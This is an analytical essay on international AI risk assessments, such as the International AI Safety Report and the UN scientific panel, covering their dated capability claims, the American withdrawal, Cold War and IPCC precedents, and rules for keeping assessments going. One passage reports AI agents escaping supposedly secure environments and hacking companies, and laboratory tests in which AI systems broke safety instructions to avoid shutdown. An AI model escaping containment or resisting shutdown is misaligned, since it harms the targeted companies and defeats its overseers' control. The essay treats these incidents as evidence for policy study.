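Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and their report came out about two months later. It lists things that most experts say general-purpose AI cannot do, including solving mathematical and scientific problems that require "novel insight". In July 2026, *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported a solution to a long-standing open problem in mathematics (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). By December, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in the field, so this item is now wrong.

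Another item is completing projects of several days independently. According to the same report, AI agents could reliably complete tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. It also cited a trend that would extend this to several hours by 2027, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. In December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the February description is clearly out of date.

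These statements may well have been fair when written, but the February edition was still the latest one ten months later, and an official who opened it in November would have found an unqualified "cannot". Statements about what AI can already do, by contrast, remain true as models improve. The UN Panel took this approach with a test of AI research skills, calling the published results "a floor, not a ceiling". Assessors who want to describe a limit should date it and name a result that would show it no longer holds.

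The February report's statement about losing control of AI is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. The February statement may still be correct, because the report defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it, and nobody has shown that these incidents went that far. But it was much less reassuring by August. The UN Panel's report also dated quickly. On 1 July it cited laboratory tests as evidence that AI systems break safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and within weeks there was evidence from real company networks of serious misbehaviour.

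### Capacity first or safety first

Before the Geneva session, the organizers spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills, computing power and institutions to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. The rankings do not show how far apart the groups were, and a government that puts capacity-building first may still worry about safety.

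Even so, the split creates a problem for the UN Panel, because most of the states that give it legitimacy can't act on its warnings about frontier models. The General Assembly appoints the members, and most of its votes belong to countries with no large AI developer. If the Panel neglected their questions, these countries could reasonably say that rich countries' worries had set the agenda. But a report mainly about training and infrastructure would be of little use to a Californian or Chinese regulator deciding how to deal with a dangerous new model.

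The Panel's July report tries to serve both. Four of its eight main findings concern who has AI and what countries need to benefit from it, which weakens the complaint by Tucker and colleagues that the Panel concentrated on the most advanced systems and catastrophic risk. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize thought the report had also given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. If they are right, the Panel may have widened the agenda while keeping the governments' first priority on it.

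The 2025 edition of the AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI. Bengio wrote that the change would help the report complement the UN Panel's work. Dividing the topics avoids duplication, but a ministry with few staff working on AI now has two reports to read. The division could also make the AI Safety Report look like the rich countries' assessment, even though India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote one of its forewords, which linked safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

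Some problems concern both safety and capacity. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. These errors, described in the UN Panel's report, could kill a patient. Preventing them takes local data, local testers and money, which is what governments mean by capacity. The Panel could choose more such subjects, because findings about them would help both health ministries and safety researchers.

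### Why the reports make no recommendations

At the briefing on 1 July, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the UN Panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. The US government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the night before. Bengio repeated that recommendations would politicize the Panel's work, and said that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. Evidence can show whether a model can break into a bank, but how long a company should have to delay the model also depends on how much people value security, openness and speed. Bengio cited the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as a warning, and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

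An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had also spent decades describing the science, and that this had not worked. The IPCC still makes no recommendations, but governments' failure to cut emissions faster has more to do with cost and conflicting interests than with a lack of instructions from scientists. Ressa argued that the Panel's restraint made its report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The American vote against the Panel suggests that restraint does not guarantee acceptance, but explicit recommendations would have made the American objection much stronger.

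The reporters were right that a list of dangers is not much use to someone who has to choose a response. The Panel could help without telling anyone what to do, by assessing how well different policies achieve a stated aim. A government that wants fewer sexual deepfakes of children, for example, would benefit from knowing whether age checks, rules for app stores or duties on developers have reduced them elsewhere. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instruments and found that they rarely include measurement of their own effects. Its planned brief on this subject may be the most useful thing it publishes before the next annual report.

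In places the Panel also breaks its own rule. Its report states that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is effectively a recommendation. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, a conclusion that favors the UN, which hosts the Panel. Both ideas may be good, but a government that suspects the Panel of wanting to regulate AI can quote these sentences as evidence. The Panel would lose little by making them conditional, for example by introducing the evidence on legal incentives with "if governments want safer systems".

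Bengio's separation of science from policy also depends on the Global Dialogue to turn the Panel's evidence into policy. The General Assembly appointed the Panel for three years but has so far authorized only one more session of the Dialogue. If governments do not renew the Dialogue, the Panel will keep producing evidence, but no UN forum will be responsible for acting on it.

### From citation to influence

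A government can cite a report to support a decision it has already made, or use a report's ideas without naming it. Showing that a report influenced a decision requires evidence that the government would have decided differently without it.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Tanner and colleagues write that the law's reporting rules cover four kinds of risk and draw on both the AI Safety Report and California's own expert report on frontier AI. Only the interim version and first full edition of the AI Safety Report came out early enough to influence the law. The California report, published in June 2025, was probably the more direct source. Two of its writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also belong to the writing group of the 2026 AI Safety Report. The AI Safety Report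 may well have shaped how legislators described the risks, but it can hardly be the reason they wanted a law, because the legislature had already passed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, before the first full edition came out, though the governor vetoed it.

The claim about China is vaguer. Participants in the same discussion said that the AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law, but the summary doesn't name a law. They may have meant the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. It distinguishes risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and wider risks that follow from its use. These resemble the report's categories but have different names, and the framework is guidance, not law. The report's interim version used its categories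 in May 2024, so it could have influenced the framework. But the scheme is simple and would fit other technologies too, so people could easily have arrived at it independently.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the UN Panel for reaching a high degree of scientific consensus in a very short time. This suggests that some Chinese academics find the Panel credible, but it does not show that officials have used its report.

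On 23 September 2026 Bengio addressed the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia are all permanent members. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. He did not mention either of the reports he leads. His comparison of AI with medicine and aviation resembles a passage in the July report about independent testing in the drug and aircraft industries, but he may simply favour the comparison. His work on the reports probably helped him get a hearing, but that influence belongs more to him than to the findings.

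The speech also tests the separation Bengio defended in July, when he said that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the Panel. Scientists should not have to give up that right, but a government that opposes licensing will find it hard to forget his views when it reads the Panel's next report. The co-chairs could reduce the problem by stating, whenever they recommend a policy, that they are not speaking for the Panel.

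In November 2026, Guterres called in Barbados for a framework on AI risks within a year. He had urged governments to act on AI long before the UN Panel existed, so the call is weak evidence that the Panel influenced him. His term ends this month, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The Panel's May 2027 report would arrive in time to inform such a framework. If negotiators then changed a draft because of the report, that would be much stronger evidence of the Panel's influence.

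The US government seems to have made its most forceful decisions about AI models this summer without relying on either international report. It restricted Anthropic's models over national security concerns about their hacking abilities. According to Hiscott and colleagues, it also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess the model. A government that can test models itself has little need for an annual summary. The reports could matter more in countries that cannot run such tests, but hardly anyone has looked for their effects there. The UN Panel could start by asking each government, before the May session, to name one decision for which it used the July report.

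## What happens when a major state stays out

The United States backed the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 but not the second in February 2026. China backed both. The first report (Bengio, 2025) lists advisory panel members from 30 countries, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The second (Bengio et al., 2026) lists the same countries except the United States.

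The Trump administration had partly inherited its support for the first edition. Writing ended in December 2024, while Joe Biden was president, and the report came out nine days after Trump took office. The United States stayed on the panel at first. In July 2025 the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* included a new American member, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. That November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries on the panel in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. According to Bengio, the United States gave feedback on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version.

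The United States gave no public reason for staying out, and the Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked for one. Officials may have disliked the findings, but the narrower 2026 edition left out some of the topics the administration least wants in AI policy, such as bias. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration had told NIST to remove diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. A general retreat from international bodies seems likelier, especially since signing would have committed the United States to very little. Both editions state that they do not represent the views of the governments that supported them.

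### What the American absence changed

The absence had little visible effect on who wrote the report. In 2025, 12 of the 30 listed writers gave an American university as their affiliation, and in 2026, 9 of 33 did. The refusal probably doesn't explain the drop, because Bengio and his team choose the writers and had also changed the report's scope. Senior advisers from Princeton, Berkeley and MIT stayed on, as did two from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

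The list of companies that reviewed drafts changed in the opposite direction. OpenAI joined it in 2026, and Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company on the 2025 list, was no longer on it. Chinese officials therefore have better grounds than American ones to complain about company review of the 2026 edition, which Washington refused to back. American companies had more chance to comment on it than before, and Chinese companies had none.

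The evidence came mostly from published research and company disclosures, which did not depend on the US government's support. The assessment more likely lost what American officials know from their own testing. Tanner and colleagues report that NIST's AI centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and made earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. An official who had seen such results could warn the writers that a sentence was wrong, even if not free to explain why. Because the Americans commented on earlier versions, this loss may have been small in 2026. It will be larger next time if they stop reading drafts.

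The report still drew interest in Washington, where the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, held a seminar with two of the writers a week after publication. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) covered the seminar for China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. The article names China among the report's supporters and describes Chinese progress on open models and safety rules, but it doesn't mention the American refusal. One article is weak evidence of opinion in Beijing, but praise like this could hurt the report in the US Congress.

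### The American exit from the IPCC

On 7 January 2026, about four weeks before the AI Safety Report came out, President Trump ordered American agencies to leave 66 international organizations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart, the UN climate convention and the United Nations University, whose staff help draft the UN Panel's reports.

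The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says that the organizations operate contrary to American "national interests, security, economic prosperity, or sovereignty". It gives the same reason for leaving the IPCC as for leaving the International Cotton Advisory Committee, so readers can't tell from it which climate findings, if any, the administration disputes.

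In practice, the United States had left a year earlier. In February 2025 it sent no diplomats to an IPCC session in China, and NASA blocked one of its participants from attending and cut funding for a technical support unit, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025). The State Department also stopped nominating authors and paying for their travel. The United States missed both IPCC sessions in 2025, its first absences since the IPCC was founded in 1988.

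American universities took over much of this work. Ten of them formed an alliance in March 2025, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU). The next month they used their status as IPCC observers to nominate more than 280 authors. More than 70 American or US-based experts hold IPCC roles and will keep them, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*. The number of American authors on the three main reports has fallen from 210 to 46 over about a decade, still more than any other country has, according to SEJ's *Despite Trump, US Scientists Continue Work on Key Global Climate Reports*. Much of the fall may have happened before the exit. Philanthropists now pay for some American authors to attend meetings, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

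The loss of money was also manageable. According to e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, the IPCC spends about $9 million a year and has used its reserves to cover the gap of about $2 million left by the American exit. But no university or foundation can replace the federal government's satellites and ocean instruments if Washington stops running them or sharing the data.

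The IPCC works by consensus, and its governments have not found it easier to agree without a frequent objector. In October 2026 the remaining governments failed, for the sixth session in a row, to agree on when to publish the main reports. They approved the 2027 budget at an online session in early December but put off the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

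### Exclusion and withdrawal compared

The Arctic Council and the AI Safety Report are each missing a major power, but other states shut Russia out of the Council, while the United States chose to leave the report. The last three rows of the table are judgements.

| | Exclusion: Russia and the Arctic Council | Withdrawal: the US and the AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The seven other Arctic states | Washington alone |
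| **Status afterwards** | Still a member, with limited contact | No nominee on the advisory panel |
| **Evidence lost** | Field measurements and the people who can explain them | Officials' comments and what they know from unpublished tests |
| **Who can reverse it** | The seven, if Russia still wants to take part | Washington, probably by nominating one person |
| **Credibility** | Lower, because the data cover less of the Arctic | Little changed so far |
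| **Salience** | Lower for any question about the whole region | Lower for American officials, who no longer help to shape it |
| **Legitimacy** | Very low in Moscow, and damaged among Indigenous organizations | Lower in Washington, and perhaps slightly higher where people suspected American control |

Exclusion is harder to undo than withdrawal, because once seven governments have agreed to shun an eighth, the first to propose a meeting looks weak. An election can end a withdrawal, though the next election can bring it back. The IPCC has made it easy to return. When the United States announced its withdrawal, the IPCC responded that participation is open to every UN member, "with or without a formal announcement" (IPCC statement, January 2026), so an American delegation could attend the next session.

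An excluded state may also decide to withdraw. Balton and Haig note that Russia has said it will stay in the Arctic Council only as long as it finds the Council "constructive". In 2023 Russia announced plans for a research community on Svalbard, separate from the main international centre there, and claimed interest from China, India, Brazil, Turkey and Thailand. If those plans succeed, Western governments that later want Russian scientists back may find them committed to other projects.

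Withdrawal can also be partial. Five months after voting against the UN Panel's members, the United States sent a White House adviser to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The United States took part in the political discussion while rejecting the panel that supplied the evidence. This is probably the form of withdrawal that designers of AI assessments should plan for, because a government gives up little by choosing it.

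### Could a rival body produce its own assessment?

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will probably be based. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI capability. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize were unimpressed, noting that no Western and few African countries had joined. One description was "more of an optics exercise".

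The American initiative, Pax Silica, is about supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands. Its first practical project, a system for tracking and speeding up shipments, is to be tried in Panama's ports. Several participants in the same discussion asked what Pax Silica offered its members, since it had published no roadmap.

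Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica produces scientific assessments. WAICO could more easily start, because it is meant to be permanent and China has state institutes that evaluate models. A report on what AI can do for developing countries would suit its purpose and might reach readers poorly served by the AI Safety Report. Pax Silica has no obvious use for a scientific panel. If Washington wanted a rival assessment, NIST would be more likely to produce it. In September 2025, NIST's AI centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. Even if the tests were sound, a government will struggle to persuade a rival with its own evaluation of that rival's products.

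A second assessment would not necessarily be harmful. If a Chinese-led panel and the UN Panel reached the same conclusion from different evidence, their agreement would be more convincing than either report alone. The danger is that each government would cite whichever report suited it and nobody would explain why the two differed. The existing assessments could reduce this danger by offering to exchange draft chapters with any serious newcomer and publish the comments. The offer would take little effort, and readers would learn something about the newcomer if it refused.

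For now the two blocs are also less separate than their names suggest. Chile, Germany and the Netherlands belong to Pax Silica and still sit with China's nominee on the AI Safety Report's panel. The US and China also began a dialogue on AI around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). That dialogue could produce shared evidence, but the other 191 UN members would see only what the two governments chose to release.

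### IIASA, an institute without governments as members

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) brought American and Soviet scientists together during the Cold War. President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed it in the 1960s, and scientific bodies from twelve countries, East and West, signed its charter in London in October 1972. The institute was based at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Its members were academies and similar bodies, so East and West Germany could both join without first settling their diplomatic disputes. An American, Howard Raiffa, was the first director, and a Soviet official, Jermen Gvishiani, chaired the council.

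This independence was only partial. The Soviet academy answered to the Soviet state, and the American member, the National Academy of Sciences, relied on federal money to pay its dues. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration, which worried about Soviet spying and wanted to cut spending, ended that funding. The National Academy withdrew, and so did Britain's Royal Society.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society in Massachusetts, then took over the American seat with money raised from private sources. The institute had less money than before, but Americans remained involved. In the same decade its researchers built RAINS, a computer model of acid rain that showed how sulphur from one European country fell on others and where cutting emissions would do the most good for the money. Governments from both halves of Europe later used the model to negotiate their 1994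 agreement on sulphur. The National Academy eventually took its seat back.

This would have been harder if the member had been a government, because a private society cannot take over the State Department's seat. The AI Safety Report has that problem, since governments nominate most of its advisory panel. But the UN, the European Union and the OECD also nominate members, so letting a national academy fill a seat its government had left empty would not be a big change. The academy's nominee could not pass on what American officials know or promise that those officials would read the report. The US government might also object that nobody had authorized the nominee, so the report should list the person under the academy's name and not the country's.

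Having national academies as members, rather than governments, does not solve the problem of exclusion. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the academies of both countries belonged to IIASA. An institute can say that it works with a Russian academy, not the Kremlin, but the Kremlin funds the academy, and the distinction is unlikely to reassure Ukrainian scientists. The stronger reason for keeping Russian researchers involved is their knowledge of subjects such as Siberia's forests, which IIASA had studied with them for decades.

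### Unofficial dialogues between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" for AI. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, participants called for emergency plans and for developers to show their systems are safe before deploying them.

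The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 was broader and more technical. It came out of a conference of more than 100 people from eleven countries, including researchers from American AI companies, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They agreed on research priorities for assessing AI's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems after deployment. The Singapore Consensus also argued that competitors can gain from sharing some safety research, as aircraft makers do from sharing accident information.

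These agreements were probably easier to reach because they commit nobody to anything. A red line against self-improvement means little until someone decides how to measure self-improvement, and a list of research priorities doesn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous current models are. An assessment requires both a way to measure what models can do and agreement on how dangerous they are.

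Chinese participants mostly work for state institutions and could hardly sign joint statements with foreigners if the authorities objected. That limits what they can say, particularly about military AI or their own government, but it also makes their signatures more informative, as some evidence of what Beijing will tolerate. American professors can criticize their president in public, and often do. Americans who work for the government or an AI company have less freedom. The NASA participant, for example, couldn't go to the IPCC meeting. Neither group can speak for its government, which is partly why they can meet.

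Several of these channels also depend on the same few people. Yao, Zhang, Hinton and Russell are all senior advisers to the AI Safety Report that Bengio chairs. Their long acquaintance makes them good at finding wording that both sides can accept, but relying on the same people means the channels could fail together. If Beijing told Yao and Zhang to stop, the dialogues and the AI Safety Report would both lose two of their most senior Chinese participants at once. Younger researchers should therefore attend too, even if their signatures attract less attention.

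### Rules that keep the work going

An AI assessment could prepare for two shocks. In one, the United States ends all cooperation, including funding and access to its officials. In the other, China blockades Taiwan and most Western governments refuse to attend meetings with Chinese officials. Six rules might help, and each has at least a partial precedent.

Written procedures would have the most immediate effect. The Arctic working groups waited a year and a half for permission to deal with Russia in writing, mainly because nobody had agreed in advance how to work without meetings. An assessment could decide now that, if members cannot meet, they will exchange written comments from the following week. Balton and Haig also recommend "tacit approval", which the working groups have long used and under which a draft becomes final if nobody objects by a set date. This stops a government from blocking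 a text by not replying. But a Chinese expert who has lost touch with colleagues in a crisis, for example, may not reply and may not have agreed to anything, so the final text should name those who never replied.

**Project-level opt-outs** let a state avoid one subject without leaving the whole assessment. Members of the European Space Agency must fund its basic science but can choose which other programmes to join. For AI, a government could decline to take part in a chapter on cyberattacks and still contribute to one on jobs. But states will opt out where their evidence is most valuable. A state that opts out of a chapter should therefore lose its influence over that chapter without being able to stop it, and the chapter should tell readers which states opted out.

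Conditions for suspension and return are the hardest to write. The seven Arctic states never said what would end their pause, so they had to negotiate each small step separately. But published conditions can also fail. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegation's vote in 2014 over Crimea. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017, and in 2019 the assembly restored its rights although Russia still held Crimea. Part of the lesson is that a body that needs the offender's dues is in a poor position to insist on its conditions. A better rule would make a suspension end automatically after a year unless two-thirds of members voted to renew it. Governments would find it uncomfortable to defend the suspension every year, but the present arrangement lets them avoid defending it at all.

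Pooled funding with a reserve protects against a large donor leaving. If the IPCC had started with half a year's spending in reserve, or $4.5 million, it could have filled the American gap of $2 million a year for a little over two years. Capping each donor at a tenth of a $9 million budget would also limit the loss from any single departure to $0.9 million, but this requires at least ten donors, and the UN Panel has four. The AI Safety Report depends even more on one government. Britain has agreed to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed" (UK government, 2025), but a future British government could lose interest before then.

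Copied archives keep existing evidence available if cooperation breaks down. For the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, scientists set up World Data Centres in the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries so that no single government held the only copy. AI institutes could do the same with test questions, scoring methods, records of past runs and the files of open models, so that no state could erase the shared record. But archives can't supply evidence that nobody has collected, and each extra copy of a dangerous cyber test adds a risk of theft. The archives should leave out the most sensitive material and note what is missing.

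Appointing deputy chairs from different blocs would make it less likely that one person's departure stops the work. In the IPCC, scientists from developed and developing countries lead each working group together. Katherine Calvin, a former NASA chief scientist, remained a co-chair after the Trump administration fired her from NASA and left the IPCC, because governments had elected her rather than her country. The AI Safety Report could appoint an American and a Chinese deputy, with written rules on who takes over from Bengio. Neither deputy should have a veto. The drawback is that people will treat the deputies as their countries' representatives regardless of the rules.

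Critics can object that this approach makes it easier for states to behave badly, because an assessment that promises to continue whatever a state does gives up one of its few penalties. The objection is partly right about withdrawal. The United States could comment on drafts, decline to sign, and still read the finished report for free. The team can't stop anyone from reading it, but it could publish every government's comments, including those from governments that later drop out, so that any state's attempts to influence the report through comments would be public.

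Excluding an aggressor from a scientific panel imposes a real but small penalty. No government would call off an invasion to keep its seat, and much of the harm from exclusion falls on the other members. However, an aggressor does gain respectability from normal cooperation. Its officials should therefore lose the right to chair, host meetings or vote on appointments, while its scientists keep working on the evidence.

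The line between a state and its scientists is not always clear, because scientists can support a war too. In March 2022 the Russian Union of Rectors published a letter backing the invasion of Ukraine, signed by the heads of many universities. The European University Association suspended the twelve Russian members whose leaders had signed. An AI assessment could likewise judge people by what they have done, removing a rector who signed such a letter but keeping a scientist who signed nothing.
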